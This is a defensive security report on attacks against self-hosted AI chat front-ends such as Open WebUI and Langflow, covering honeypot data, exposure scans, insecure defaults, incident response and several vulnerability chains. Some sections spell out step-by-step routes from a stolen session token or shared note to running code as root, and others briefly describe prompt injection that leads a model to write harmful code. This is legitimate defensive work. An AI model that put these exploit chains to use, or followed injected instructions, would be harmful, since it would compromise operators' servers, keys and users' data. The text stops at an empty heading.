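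Honeypots yield plenty of data, but about servers that nobody really uses. Researchers deliberately install a vulnerable version and leave it open, so the eight days that VulnCheck's decoy lasted don't apply to a typical installation. The totals are also hard to interpret. Reiter and colleagues report more than 15,000 successful attempts through three Langflow flaws, but one automated script can succeed on the same decoy repeatedly. CrowdSec saw attempts on the profile-picture flaw from 275 IP addresses in 13 days. Those addresses might belong to 275 attackers or to a handful with rented servers, and some could belong to researchers.

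Estimating the risk to a real server requires knowing how many vulnerable servers exist and how many have been compromised. Neither honeypots nor CISA's catalogue can provide the second number. The catalogue records that exploitation has happened, but not how often.

There are some counts of real infections for related software. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) describes cryptomining malware found mostly on AI tools such as LiteLLM and Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), from Microsoft, reports credential theft, cryptomining and attempts to keep access in attacks on exposed AI systems, including LiteLLM. Attackers therefore likely do the same things on real machines as on the decoys, but neither source shows that they got in through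 a front-end's tool feature.

The honeypots are better evidence about speed and methods. A vulnerable Langflow server open to the internet is likely to be attacked within days, and sometimes within a day of a new advisory. There is much less evidence about Open WebUI, only one documented intrusion and the prompt-injection attempts Wiz reported. All of these companies sell products for detecting attacks, which gives them a reason to publish their most dramatic cases. Wiz advises treating any AI server on the internet without a login as already compromised. That is a sensible precaution, but nobody has shown that most such servers are compromised.

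### Signs that a defender could have seen

Nearly all of these intruders did things that a web server for chatting with a model seldom does.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The web server starts a shell or a compiler | Shells on the Langflow honeypots; a compiler in the Open WebUI intrusion | Installing a Python package |
| A new service or scheduled job | `ptorch_updater`; the hourly job on VulnCheck's decoy | An administrator's own update |
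| Traffic to mining pools, unknown chat servers or services that confirm an attack | All the intrusions above, in different combinations | A Tool that really does post to Discord |
| A library that loads itself into other programs | The Open WebUI intrusion | Some monitoring software |
| The audit log stops | VulnCheck's decoy | Maintenance |

The shell is the most useful of these for detection. Open WebUI and Langflow don't need to open one to answer questions, so an alert for it works even if nobody knows about the flaw that let the attacker in. But the alert can miss attacks through in-process extensions, because a Tool can steal keys and chats in plain Python without starting another program. Wiz's claim that such monitoring catches exploitation however the attacker got in is therefore too optimistic for these extensions. The attackers on the honeypots used shells out of habit. A more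 careful attacker would leave only the outgoing connection as evidence, and perhaps the Tool itself.

It therefore helps to know which addresses the server normally contacts. On many installations these are just a model provider, a search service and a few internal systems, so a connection to anything else is worth checking. Where people can save Tools freely, the list of normal addresses soon becomes too long to be useful.

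Administrators should also avoid relying on the suspect machine's own reports. In the Open WebUI intrusion, the process list could leave out the miner. It is much harder to hide a miner from monitoring that runs outside the container and watches requests to the operating system, or from a graph of processor or graphics-card use, which would stay high through the night.

### Isolate, rebuild and replace every secret

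An administrator who finds one of these signs should first disconnect the server from all networks, including the internal one, but leave it running. One of the miners in Wiz's study deleted its own files after starting and kept running in memory, so a restart would have erased the best evidence. If possible, the administrator should copy the memory and disk before changing anything else.

Stolen keys still work after the server is isolated, so the administrator has to revoke them at each provider straight away, even though the service stays down until new ones are in place. The new keys should go only into the rebuilt server, because the intruder may be able to read any that are put on the old one.

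Deleting the malicious Tool doesn't undo what its code has done, so it is safer to build a new server from a clean image, with a current version of Open WebUI and the login switched on. Restoring a complete backup of the database can bring back the malicious Tool, which would run the next time the server loads it. One intruder on VulnCheck's decoys also left a copy of their program in the storage volume, which survives when somebody replaces the container. An operator can restore chats and accounts from a backup after checking for unfamiliar administrators, but should read every Tool and Function before restoring it.

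"Every secret" covers more than the model provider's key:

- the passwords for databases and the keys for cloud accounts
- any key that people wrote into a Tool's source or settings
- the credentials that the front-end uses for tool servers
- the key that signs login tokens, since whoever has it can keep forging logins after everyone has changed their password
- on a Windows machine, the passwords and Discord logins of the people who used it

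Sysdig recommends changing the keys on any Langflow server that was open to the internet, even without proof of a break-in. That seems right, since replacing the keys takes an afternoon and the theft on VulnCheck's decoy took 20 seconds. Afterwards, the administrator should check the providers' bills and access logs for use of the old keys, and inspect the other machines the server could reach.

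## How many servers are exposed, and which settings leave them open?

Scans in 2025 and 2026 each found between about 12,000 and 37,000 Open WebUI servers on the public internet. Two of the scans also checked for servers that anyone could access without logging in. One found 24 and the other found 7.

News reports about "exposed" AI servers often don't distinguish between three conditions. An *exposed instance* is an installation that anyone on the internet can reach, even if all they see is a login page. Some exposed instances let visitors in without a login, and some of those also let visitors add code, as the server in the 2025 intrusion did.

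When an Open WebUI server has no login, visitors can usually add code to it, because each one becomes an administrator. This isn't true of all AI software. For example, a company's support chatbot needs no login, but its visitors can only ask it questions. A server with a login page can also let strangers add code, if anyone can register and every account can save Tools. A scanner that looks for missing logins would count that server as protected.

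### What the scans found

Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* describes a 2026 scan by the security company Intruder. The company searched Certificate Transparency logs, which are public lists of the certificates websites use for encrypted connections. It selected names that suggested AI software, such as those beginning with `ai.` or `llm.`, and found about a million services to scan.

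Of more than 12,000 Open WebUI servers, 24 (about 0.2%) had no login, as did 25 of more than 300 Langflow servers (about 8%). Of more than 2,650 Flowise servers, 92 (3.5%) let anyone view their workflows, prompts and connections. Since the totals are minimums, the true percentages may be slightly lower.

The Flowise figure is the hardest to interpret. Marr writes that an attacker could have changed the workflows, and that the code tools on one server would likely have allowed code execution. Intruder doesn't report trying this on the 92 servers. Flowise also hid the stored credential values on the server Marr describes in most detail.

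Marr calls AI infrastructure more exposed and misconfigured than any other software Intruder has investigated. This may be fair for Ollama, since 31% of the Ollama servers Intruder queried answered a greeting sent without a login, but it doesn't describe Open WebUI well.

An academic study found even fewer open servers. Hou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected systems, to find 320,102 services running 15 kinds of LLM software in April 2025, including 37,242 running Open WebUI. They then sent requests without credentials to nine of Open WebUI's API addresses, and 7 servers (0.02%) answered. None of the nine addresses involved Tools, so the test doesn't show whether a stranger could have saved a Tool.

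It may also have missed servers without a login. A server that signs every visitor in automatically could still reject an API request sent without a session token.

An earlier version of the study, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025), gives another reason not to rely on the 0.02% figure. It tested a sample of 381 Open WebUI servers and got answers from 2. If only 7 of all 37,242 servers answer, a random sample of 381 should include two or more of them about once in 470 tries. Either many servers changed between the tests or the researchers counted answers differently. The Ollama results suggest the second explanation, since the same 309 answers appear as 80% of a sample of 384 in the earlier version and as 35% of a sample of 877 in the later one. More than half of those 309 answers were generic replies with no real content.

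Two more counts show only how many servers are reachable. Hernandez and Rizzo, who investigated the 2025 intrusion, reported about 17,000 Open WebUI servers from Shodan, a search engine similar to FOFA. Censys (2026), a company that scans the internet continuously, counted about 183,000 addresses running AI tools in October 2025 and more than 294,000 nine months later.

| Scan | Date | What it counted | Open WebUI servers | Open WebUI without a login |
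|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 320,102 services, 15 products | 37,242 | 7 answered a request |
| Hernandez and Rizzo | 2025 | Results on Shodan | About 17,000 | No figure |
| Marr | 2026 | About 1 million services with AI-related names | More than 12,000 | 24 |
| Censys | October 2025 to mid-2026 | 183,000 rising to 294,000 IP addresses, 43 products | No figure | No figure |

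### Why the totals differ

The April 2025 total of 320,000 counts services, while the October total of 183,000 counts IP addresses, and one address can host many services. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under a single domain name that used only two addresses, and Censys would count those services as two. The totals therefore don't establish that the amount of exposed AI software fell between April and October and then recovered.

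Ollama makes up nearly half of the 320,102 services. It runs models and has no feature like Open WebUI's Tools, so a large number of exposed Ollama servers is weak evidence of how many servers let strangers save a Tool. The 15 products in the academic study do not include Langflow or Flowise.

For Open WebUI alone, repeated domain names barely affect the count. The suspicious domains that Hou and colleagues list account for about 35 of the 37,242 servers. A more serious problem is that nearly all the Open WebUI servers in the data answered on port 443 or port 8080, and none on port 3000, which the usual installation commands open to the outside. (A port is a number that directs network traffic to a particular program on a machine.) The researchers' search seems to have left out port 3000, so the real number of exposed servers in April 2025 was probably higher.

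Intruder's method has a different gap, since it can find only servers with a domain name. About 45% of the Open WebUI servers in the academic data had none and were reachable only by IP address. People who set up a domain name and a certificate have probably taken some care with the rest of the setup, so the share without a login may be higher among the servers Intruder couldn't find.

### How many servers could a stranger add code to?

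Applying Intruder's 0.2% to the 37,242 servers in the larger count gives about 75 Open WebUI servers without a login. This is a rough estimate because the two scans ran at different times and found servers in different ways. The real number could be several times higher if the nameless servers are much more likely to lack a login. But nothing in these scans suggests that strangers can get into thousands of Open WebUI servers, and a headline figure of 17,000 exposed instances doesn't imply that they can.

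Some of the open servers may be honeypots, since security companies run them for both Open WebUI and Langflow. Even a handful would noticeably change a count of 24 or 25.

An open server is at risk even if few others are open. A script can check 12,000 addresses quickly, so an attacker can find the open ones even if 11,976 require a password.

The share of Langflow servers without a login understates the risk, because several of Langflow's flaws let strangers run code even where the login is on. Attackers may only need to be able to reach a server running a vulnerable version. Censys therefore treats any exposed Langflow server as a critical finding, and reports that the number of exposed servers grew by 169% in nine months. Updates can also lag badly. When Intruder sampled installations of one AI product, which Marr doesn't name, over 90% had serious known vulnerabilities. A week later,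 somebody had found a new way to run code remotely, and none of the sampled installations had the fix.

### The settings that let strangers in

Open WebUI's most important defaults are fairly cautious. The table gives them with safer values for a server that several people share.

| Setting | Default | Safer value on a shared server |
|---|---|---|
| Login (`WEBUI_AUTH`) | On | On |
| First administrator | The first person to create an account | An account set in advance with `WEBUI_ADMIN_EMAIL` and `WEBUI_ADMIN_PASSWORD` |
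| Sign-up (`ENABLE_SIGNUP`) | On, in an older reference | Off, unless people have to register themselves |
| Role of new users (`DEFAULT_USER_ROLE`) | `pending` | `pending` |
| Permission to create Tools (`workspace.tools`) | Off for ordinary users | Off for everyone except a small, trusted group |
| Key that signs login tokens (`WEBUI_SECRET_KEY`) | Random in Docker if unset, in the same older reference | A long random string that nobody has published |
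| Port in the usual Docker command | `3000:8080`, on every network interface | `127.0.0.1:3000:8080`, behind a proxy |

The sign-up and signing-key defaults come from an old copy of Open WebUI's reference, *Environment Variable Configuration*. Newer releases may behave differently, so administrators should check the sign-up switch in the admin panel's general settings.

#### Login

Open WebUI requires an email address and password unless the owner sets `WEBUI_AUTH` to `False` before anyone creates an account. Open WebUI's *Docker images and tags* calls the result "single-user mode", gives a command for it, and warns that the owner can't switch to multiple accounts later. Someone who starts alone and then wants to invite colleagues presumably has to begin again with an empty database, and may put that off. A proxy with its own password would keep strangers out in the meantime, but everyone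 who got past it would still be an administrator.

Many people copy a configuration without choosing the login setting themselves. Docker's Open WebUI guide contains six complete configurations, five of which switch the login off. The sixth is under a heading about enabling authentication, which the guide recommends "for multi-user setups or security". MyNixOS's *services.open-webui.environment*, a reference page for the Linux system NixOS, also uses a disabled login as its example. Laradock, a collection of ready-made Docker setups for developers, leaves the login on but explains how to skip it because signing in repeatedly "gets old on a dev machine", a reasonable complaint if only one person can reach the machine.

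#### The first administrator

On a new installation, whoever creates the first account becomes the administrator. This is usually the owner, soon after starting the server. But if the server is already online and the owner hasn't created an account yet, a stranger can take the role. A scanner would reach a page that requires an account and might well count the server as protected.

Open WebUI's *Roles* describes a way to close this gap. If the owner sets an administrator's email address and password in the environment variables, the server creates that account when it first starts and turns off sign-up. The variables have no effect once any account exists, so setting them later doesn't remove the administrator role from someone who signed up first.

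Before version 0.9.0 the rule also had a bug. When someone logged in through LDAP or OAuth, two common ways of using an organisation's existing accounts, the server checked whether any users existed and then created the new user in a separate step. Two people who logged in at almost the same moment could both pass the check. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2730* (2026) records that this could produce several administrators. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45675*, the developers had already fixed the same mistake for the ordinary sign-up form, but not for LDAP or OAuth logins.

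#### Sign-up and the role of new users

Open sign-up is fairly harmless if new accounts start as `pending` and wait for an administrator's approval. If they start as `user`, a stranger can chat at once and gets the permissions every user has. If they start as `admin`, anyone who signs up controls the server. Open WebUI's documentation says to use `admin` "with caution", which seems too mild a warning for a server on the internet.

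The pending role gives less protection on very old installations. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44567* (2026), versions before 0.1.124 didn't properly check users' roles for API requests, so pending users could bypass the approval requirement.

#### Permission to save Tools

An administrator can grant `workspace.tools` to a group or to everyone through the Default Permissions. According to Open WebUI, permissions are additive, so no group can take away a permission that the defaults or another group have granted. If the defaults give everyone access to Tools, adding the interns to a "no Tools" group does not remove their access. The safe approach is to leave the permission off in the defaults and grant it only to a few people the administrator would trust with a command line on the server.

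This setting is much more dangerous when combined with the previous two. Suppose a university department leaves sign-up open so that students can register, sets the new role to `user` to avoid approving hundreds of accounts, and turns on Tools for everyone because one course needs them. Together, these settings let anyone on the internet register and run code on the department's server, and neither Intruder's scan nor the academic one would have detected the problem.

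#### The signing key

After a login, the server signs the session token with a secret key so that nobody can forge one. The commands in *Docker images and tags* contain the line `WEBUI_SECRET_KEY=your-secret-key`. Someone who copies a command without replacing `your-secret-key` gives the server a key that anyone can read in the documentation. A forger may also need an account's internal identifier, but there is no good reason to rely on that obstacle when replacing the key with a random string takes a few seconds.

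Marr describes similar problems in other AI projects, including fixed passwords in installation examples. None of the scans counts how many Open WebUI servers use the published key.

#### The port and the proxy

The usual Docker command for Open WebUI includes `-p 3000:8080`, which connects port 3000 on the machine to port 8080 inside the container. Unless the owner adds an address to this setting, Docker accepts connections from every network the machine belongs to. The instructions tell the reader to open `http://localhost:3000`, and because `localhost` always means "this computer", it is easy to assume that nobody else can connect. On Linux, Docker also writes its own network rules, which can let through traffic that the owner thought a firewall was blocking.

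The port setting `127.0.0.1:3000:8080` allows connections only from programs on the same machine. A *reverse proxy*, a separate web server in front of Open WebUI, can then receive visitors and encrypt the connection. ops-library's *Open WebUI Deploy Role*, an installation script by an outside developer, uses this arrangement by default. Docker's guide also has a Linux variant with `network_mode: host`, where the container shares the machine's network connection. Restricting the published port has no effect in that variant, so the owner has to limit the address Open WebUI listens on.

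The listening address matters even more when a proxy also handles logins. Open WebUI can accept a user's email address from a *trusted header*, a line that the proxy adds to each request after checking who the person is. If strangers can bypass the proxy and reach Open WebUI directly, they can add the header themselves and sign in as anyone, including an administrator. The Open WebUI documentation says to let only the proxy connect, for example by having the server listen only on the local machine.

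### From a laptop to a shared server

Most of these choices make sense on a laptop. The only user owns the machine and can already run any program on it, so a login adds little and permission to save Tools gives the user no new abilities. A home router normally blocks connections from outside, so a port that is open on every network can be reached only from within the household. If the owner copies the same configuration to a rented server with a public address, anyone on the internet can reach the port.

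A server with no login works normally for its intended users, so they have no reason to complain, whereas they would complain right away if a mistake made the login too strict.

According to its security policy, Open WebUI is "designed for private, trusted networks" and its defaults favour easy setup. The project's *Advanced Topics* guide is for people moving from "it runs on my laptop" to "it serves my entire organization", and it covers databases, logs and, on a separate page, security. People tend to look up databases and logs when the server slows down or crashes, but a missing login doesn't cause a similar problem that would lead them to the security page.

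Hou and colleagues criticise LLM software in general for putting easy installation ahead of safe defaults. Marr similarly found projects that give new users a powerful account without a login. That criticism only partly fits Open WebUI. By default, login is on, new users wait for approval and ordinary users can't save Tools. Someone has to weaken those settings, often by following another organisation's quick-start guide. The project is more responsible for the placeholder key and the open port, since both are in its own commands.

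Test and training systems, like the one in the 2025 intrusion, are a particular problem because people don't expect them to last. A team may switch off the login for a training session, then put the machine online so a colleague can try it from home. Intruder found Flowise servers whose owners clearly thought they were internal. Hou and colleagues found public services with certificates issued for `localhost`, which suggests their owners expected only local access.

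Building a new server for shared use is safer than putting the test system online, especially since single-user mode doesn't allow a later switch to multiple accounts. The administrator can check the new server by loading its address on a phone with Wi-Fi turned off. If a chat box appears without a login, the server is open to everyone. If the page offers sign-up, registering a test account will show whether new users need approval. The administrator still has to read the Default Permissions and every group's permissions to find out who can save Tools.

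## How can an attacker reach the feature on a server that requires a login?

An attacker can impersonate a user who is allowed to save extensions, or find a request that the server carries out without properly checking who sent it. Open WebUI has had flaws of both kinds, and the project had fixed four of them by July 2026. Each of the four could let an attacker run code with only an ordinary account or a web address that a user was willing to connect to.

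Large web applications often have flaws like these, but the damage is usually limited. An attacker who steals a login to a shared calendar can read and change the calendar, but needs another, rarer kind of flaw to run programs on its server. Open WebUI lets any user with the right permission run programs on its server. Unless the administrator has turned off the plugin system, an attacker who steals a login with that permission can do the same, so a bug in a note editor can let them run a program as root.

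### A stolen identity: CVE-2025-64496

Open WebUI can let users connect to model servers they choose through a feature called Direct Connections. After a user enters a server's web address, its models appear in the chat page's model list. *Vulnerability Discovered in Open WebUI Enables Account Takeover and Remote Code Execution* (Simonovich, 2026) describes how a malicious server could take over the account of anyone who sent it a message. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, discovered the flaw.

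A model server usually sends its answer in small pieces, called events, so that the words appear on the page as the model produces them. Most events contain text, but the page also accepted events named `execute` and ran the JavaScript inside them without checking which server had sent them. A malicious server could therefore answer a prompt such as "Summarise my project notes" with JavaScript that the page would run.

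The browser ran this program as part of the Open WebUI page. The program could therefore read the session token, which the browser kept in `localStorage`, where any script on the page can read it. The program sent the token to the attacker, who could then act as the user.

The attacker's access depended on the victim's permissions. An ordinary user's token gave access to that person's chats and documents, including any passwords pasted into a chat, but did not let the attacker run code on the server. With the token of a user who had the `workspace.tools` permission, the attacker could save a Tool. An administrator's token also let them add a Function, the route mentioned in MITRE's official record of the flaw, *Open WebUI Affected by an External Model Server (Direct Connections) Code Injection* (2025).

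The attack required an administrator to turn on Direct Connections, which is off by default, and a user to add the attacker's server and send it a message. In one of Simonovich's two scenarios, a colleague shares a model address on Slack. In the other, someone in an online community recommends a "free GPT-4 alternative". These seem to be illustrations rather than reported incidents, but they are plausible because the feature exists for people who want to try unfamiliar models.

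Simonovich reported the flaw on 8 October 2025. The developers' first patch came eleven days later but was incomplete. Version 0.6.35 fixed the flaw by blocking `execute` events from Direct Connections. The project disclosed the flaw on 7 November. MITRE's description gives the vulnerable versions as "0.6.224 and prior", which must be a typing error, because the same record lists every version before 0.6.35 as affected.

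GitHub gave the flaw a severity score of 7.3 on CVSS, the usual scale from 0 to 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 8.0. The NVD's *FKIE_CVE-2025-64496* (2025) contains both assessments, which differ only on whether the attack can stop the system from working. GitHub rated this impact "none" and the NVD rated it "high". Presumably GitHub assumed an ordinary victim, whose stolen account wouldn't let the attacker shut down the server, while the NVD assumed a victim whose permissions would.

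An Open WebUI server can cancel individual login tokens only if the administrator has connected it to Redis, a separate data store, according to an Open WebUI advisory reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN742* (2026), a bulletin from the security team of France's research and education network. Without Redis, a stolen token keeps working after the victim logs out. The administrator can instead replace the signing key, which ends everyone's session.

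Even with Redis, versions from 0.9.0 up to but not including 0.10.0 still accepted cancelled tokens for live connections, such as those for shared notes and terminals. The server refused these tokens for ordinary requests, so an attacker couldn't use one to save a Tool.

### Other scripts that reach the same token

The fix in 0.6.35 closed one route to the session token but left the token where scripts could read it. Any later *cross-site scripting* (XSS) flaw, which lets an attacker make a website run their script in another person's browser, could therefore have the same result.

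One such flaw appeared in version 0.10.0 of Open WebUI, which displays mathematical formulas with a library called KaTeX. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-70492*, when KaTeX failed in a certain way, the page inserted the formula's source as live HTML, including any script in it. An attacker could put such a formula in a shared chat or a channel and wait for an administrator to read it. Version 0.11.0 fixed the problem. This flaw was probably easier to exploit than the one Simonovich found, because nobody had to turn on Direct Connections or connect to a strange server.

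In another case, the attacker's code started as Python in the victim's browser. Before version 0.10.0, Pyodide ran such code with the Open WebUI page's identity, so the code could send requests as the logged-in user. *CVE-2026-59214* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes an attack in which the victim opens a prepared chat and clicks Run. If the victim is an administrator, the code can use administrator-only features to run more code on the server. Pyodide is now isolated by default, which addresses this problem.

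An attacker could also start from a different website. GitLab's *GHSA-6xcp-7mpr-m7wm* (2026) describes a mistake in the rules about which other sites may send requests to Open WebUI through a visitor's browser. Combined with a weakness in how the server checked sessions, this mistake let an attacker run code on the server after one click by a logged-in administrator. In the default container, the code ran as root.

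### A missing check: CVE-2026-45395

The owner of a Tool in Open WebUI can let a colleague edit it by giving them *write access*, which the application also offers for prompts and collections of documents. Write access to a prompt only lets the colleague change text, but saving an edit to a Tool also runs the edited code on the server.

Before version 0.9.5, the permission checks did not account for this difference. The server checked for `workspace.tools` or the permission to import Tools when someone created a Tool, but when someone edited one, it checked only whether they owned it, had write access to it or were an administrator.

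GitHub's *GHSA-P4FX-23FQ-JFG6* (2026) explains the attack with two users. Alice is allowed to create Tools, and she gives Bob write access to one of hers so that he can improve its description. Bob, who isn't allowed to create Tools, replaces the code in Alice's Tool, and the server runs it.

In the reporter's test, the administrator had turned off `workspace.tools` for everyone before Bob's edit. The server correctly refused to let Bob create a new Tool, but then ran the code in the one he had edited. The published check suggests that Alice, as the owner, could also have replaced the code in her old Tools after losing the permission. An administrator who took the permission away from a developer they no longer trusted could reasonably but wrongly have assumed that the developer could no longer run code.

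The reporter proposed checking for the permission only when an edit changes the code, so that people like Bob could still correct a name or a description. That seems sensible, since a description doesn't run as code. Version 0.9.5 fixed the vulnerability.

An administrator who relies on an automatic scanner may never have received a warning. GitHub's database files the flaw under npm, the package system for JavaScript, although Open WebUI's server is a Python program. A scanner that looks up only the installed Python packages could miss it.

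An AI agent at GitHub Security Lab (2026) found another missing check in version 0.6.43. A user could call any Tool on the server by naming it in a chat request, even without access to it, and the server would use its own stored credentials for the call. The user couldn't supply new code this way, so the damage depended on the Tools already there. An intruder would gain little from a weather Tool but might get the customer database from one for the sales team.

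GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Open-Webui package* lists a flaw in Open WebUI's connection for interactive terminals. The server checked that the user had logged in, but not that an administrator had approved the account. On a server with open sign-up and a connected terminal server, a stranger could register and get a command line. The commands would run on the terminal server, not in the front-end's process.

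### A confused session: CVE-2026-59216

Each Open WebUI tab keeps a live connection to the server, and the server gives that connection an ID. The server uses the ID as an address for sending data to the right tab, not as a password. For example, when a model writes Python for Pyodide, the server sends the code to the tab that requested it.

Before version 0.10.0, Open WebUI's server took the browser address to which it sent Python code and tool calls from the chat request, where the sender could put any address. The server checked that somebody was connected at that address, but not that it was the sender. One user could therefore have Python code or a tool call delivered to another user's browser. CERT-Renater reproduces Open WebUI's advisory on this flaw, GHSA-74h3-cxq7-vc5q.

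An attacker still had to find out the victim's address, and shared notes made that easy. When several people have a note open, the server told each of them the connection IDs of the others, even if they had permission only to read the note. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker, who has an ordinary account, shares a note with the victim.
2. The victim opens the note, and the attacker learns the ID of the victim's connection.
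3. The attacker sends a chat request that gives the victim's ID in place of their own, using a model whose output they control.
4. The server delivers the resulting code to the victim's browser, where it runs with the victim's login.
5. If the victim is an administrator, the code can save a new Function, which the server then runs.

The victim doesn't have to click Run or approve anything. The reporter tested the attack on the official container for version 0.9.6, and the code on the server ran as root. According to the advisory, the victim must be an administrator for the last step to work. A victim with the `workspace.tools` permission should also be enough, since code acting as that user could save a Tool.

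Since version 0.10.0, the server has used the sender's login to check that they own the connection, so an attacker can't do anything with the ID of someone else's connection. The advisory also recommends that the server stop revealing these IDs, but only as an extra precaution.

The same bulletin covers CVE-2026-59224, a flaw in Open WebUI's terminal feature that let one user impersonate another. Some installations give each user a separate terminal container, and the front-end sends the user's identity to the terminal system. A user could alter this information in transit. If they also knew the ID of another user's active terminal session, which a shared chat might reveal, they could attach to that person's running command line. Version 0.10.0 also fixed this flaw. Running code in separate containers protects the front-end, but the front-end must then connect each user to the right container.

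### A switch with no effect: CVE-2026-45672

Administrators can turn off code execution in Open WebUI by setting `ENABLE_CODE_EXECUTION` to `false`. Before version 0.8.12, one address on the server ignored the setting. Any user with an approved account could send Python to that address, and the server passed the code to Jupyter.

GitHub's *GHSA-482j-2pq6-q5w4* (2026) describes a test on version 0.8.11 in which the reporter confirmed that the configuration showed code execution as off, then ran code anyway and used it to read data from an internal service. The server now checks the setting before it contacts Jupyter and refuses the request if the administrator has turned code execution off.

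The flaw mattered only on servers connected to a Jupyter server, which isn't the default. The code ran in the Jupyter container, so the attacker could access only the files there and the services that Jupyter could reach. On many installations, those services include ones in other containers on the same machine.

An administrator who has turned off code execution doesn't need a Jupyter server. Disconnecting it or shutting it down would have made the flaw harmless, because nothing would have been left to run the code. For other features that depend on a separate program, stopping that program is also more reliable than configuring the front-end not to use it.

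### The September 2026 advisories

Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for open-webui in pypi* lists 18 advisories from September 2026, six rated high severity and twelve moderate. None describes code execution on the front-end server.

| What the flaw lets an attacker do | Advisories | Possible route to code on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Act as another user | 3 | Yes, if that user may save Tools or Functions |
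| Sign in despite a rule that should keep them out | 2 | Only if new accounts may save Tools |
| Make the server contact blocked or internal addresses | 3 | Indirect, for example through credentials found there |
| Read, change or delete other people's data | 5 | None described |
| Stall the server or disrupt its alerts | 5 | None described |

The three flaws that let an attacker act as another user deserve the most attention. Corgea, which sells code-scanning software, lists their scores as 8.7, 8.1 and 6.8.

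CVE-2026-87995 has the highest score. People with a terminal server can run a small website on it and preview the site inside Open WebUI. The preview had a sandbox, but its settings let the site's scripts run as part of the Open WebUI page. Anyone with access to a shared terminal server could use this to run a script in a colleague's session. The developers had already addressed the same mistake in file previews, in an advisory about a month older. Open WebUI's fixes have missed neighbouring code before, as with the bug that could create several first administrators.

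CVE-2026-87016 affects servers that use an organisation's existing logins through OAuth and keep their data in SQLite. The server looked up accounts by the identifier from the login service, but it accepted partial matches and wildcard characters. An identifier with a wildcard could match somebody else's account, possibly an administrator's. This was probably hard to exploit on most installations, because the attacker would need some influence over their own identifier, which the login service usually assigns.

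The third, CVE-2026-87015, concerns external tool servers. If a chat used more than one, a server that should have received only its own key could also receive the user's Open WebUI session cookies. Whoever ran that server could then act as the user.

Administrators can't stop at version 0.10.0. It fixed the last of the four flaws above but introduced the formula flaw, which lasted until 0.11.0. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-88001* (2026) gives 0.11.1 as the first safe version for one of the September flaws, in which the server followed redirects to internal addresses.

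### What the attacker needs from other people

The four main flaws differ a good deal in how much help an attacker needed.

| Flaw | Necessary victim | Necessary settings or sharing | Where the code runs | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64496 | An administrator or a user with `workspace.tools` | Direct Connections on (off by default) | Front-end server | 0.6.35 |
| CVE-2026-45395 | None | Write access to somebody's Tool | Front-end server | 0.9.5 |
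| CVE-2026-59216 | An administrator, for code on the server | Code interpreter on; a shared note | The victim's browser, then the front-end server | 0.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-45672 | None | Jupyter connected (not the default) | Jupyter container | 0.8.12 |

Many servers don't meet these conditions. A hobbyist who is the only user has nobody to share Tools or notes with, and most installations probably never connect Jupyter. In a November 2025 assessment included in MITRE's record of the Direct Connections flaw, CISA noted a public demonstration but no attacks, and judged that attackers couldn't automate it. The one documented intrusion on an Open WebUI server didn't involve any of the four, because that server didn't require a login.

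The conditions are less reassuring in a large organisation, where people normally share notes and Tools, and the attacker may be a curious employee or someone who has guessed an employee's password. An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-45395 even where no ordinary user had the `workspace.tools` permission, because an administrator could write a Tool and give a colleague write access to it. The administrator would have had no reason to think that this gave the colleague control of the server.

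The severity scores don't reflect these differences well. GitLab gives CVE-2026-45395 a 7.2, the lowest of the four scores, although the attacker's code ran on the front-end server and the attacker didn't have to trick anyone. CVE-2026-45672 has the highest score, 8.8, although its code ran in a separate container that most installations don't have. The two assessments differ only in the privileges the attacker needs, which are rated "high" for editing the Tool and "low" for using Jupyter. The scorer may have counted write access to the Tool as a high privilege. If the scorer had treated Bob as the ordinary user he is, the Tool flaw would also have scored 8.8.

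Requiring an administrator as the victim also limits the risk less than it seems to, because the administrator of a small server probably uses the same account for everyday chatting. That person opens shared notes, reads channels and tries new models like everyone else. An administrator can avoid this by using a second, ordinary account without `workspace.tools` for daily use, and logging in as administrator only for maintenance, in a separate browser profile. A malicious script in the everyday session could still steal that account's chats, but it couldn't save a Tool or a Function.

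## Can harmful code arrive without an attacker touching the server?

Yes, an administrator can import an extension that a stranger wrote, or paste in settings that make the server start a program. A model can also write harmful code after reading a document that an attacker prepared. The attacker doesn't need an account on the server or a flaw in its login, because a trusted person or the model brings the code in.

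### One-click imports

Open WebUI's community site hosts hundreds of Tools and Functions. An administrator can install one by clicking Import, without restarting the server. Open WebUI calls the listings "community-submitted and unaudited" and warns that neither a high star count nor a place on its page of highlighted plugins means anyone has checked the code. People give stars to extensions that work, so a weather Tool with accurate forecasts could collect hundreds of stars while also sending the server's provider keys to its author.

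The project advises users to read a plugin's source code before installing it, but this is difficult for the many people who want ready-made extensions because they don't write Python. The project also suggests trying a plugin on a non-production server first. That would expose a cryptocurrency miner that starts immediately, but malicious code can wait a week or run only if the database holds real chats.

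An extension may also install code that is not in its own source. One of the highlighted plugins, which exports chats to Word, installs four Python packages, each with its own maintainers, so an administrator who reads only the plugin's source will miss the code in those packages.

A harmless extension can also become harmful later if its author sells the project or loses control of an account. Importing copies the source text into the server's database, so a new version on the community site should not reach the server until someone imports it. An administrator who has used the extension for months may not read the code again before importing the new version. Open WebUI keeps every saved version of a Tool or Function and can show the differences, so reading only the changed lines is a practical compromise.

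That comparison doesn't help with packages. If a Tool's header names a package without a version number, a server that doesn't have the package yet normally installs the newest release. Someone who replaces the server's container may therefore get a release that came out that morning, even though the Tool's source hasn't changed. Naming an exact version in the header or building the packages into the server's image prevents this.

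Some extensions load code even later. The highlighted Reveal.js Slide Deck Builder gets its slide software from a content delivery network (CDN), a group of servers that distribute files for other websites. It also requires the user setting "iframe Sandbox Allow Same Origin", which, as the name suggests, lets the slides run with the identity of the Open WebUI page. If someone tampered with the file on the CDN, the altered script could probably steal the session token of anyone who opened a slide deck, including an administrator.

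### Malicious extensions found so far

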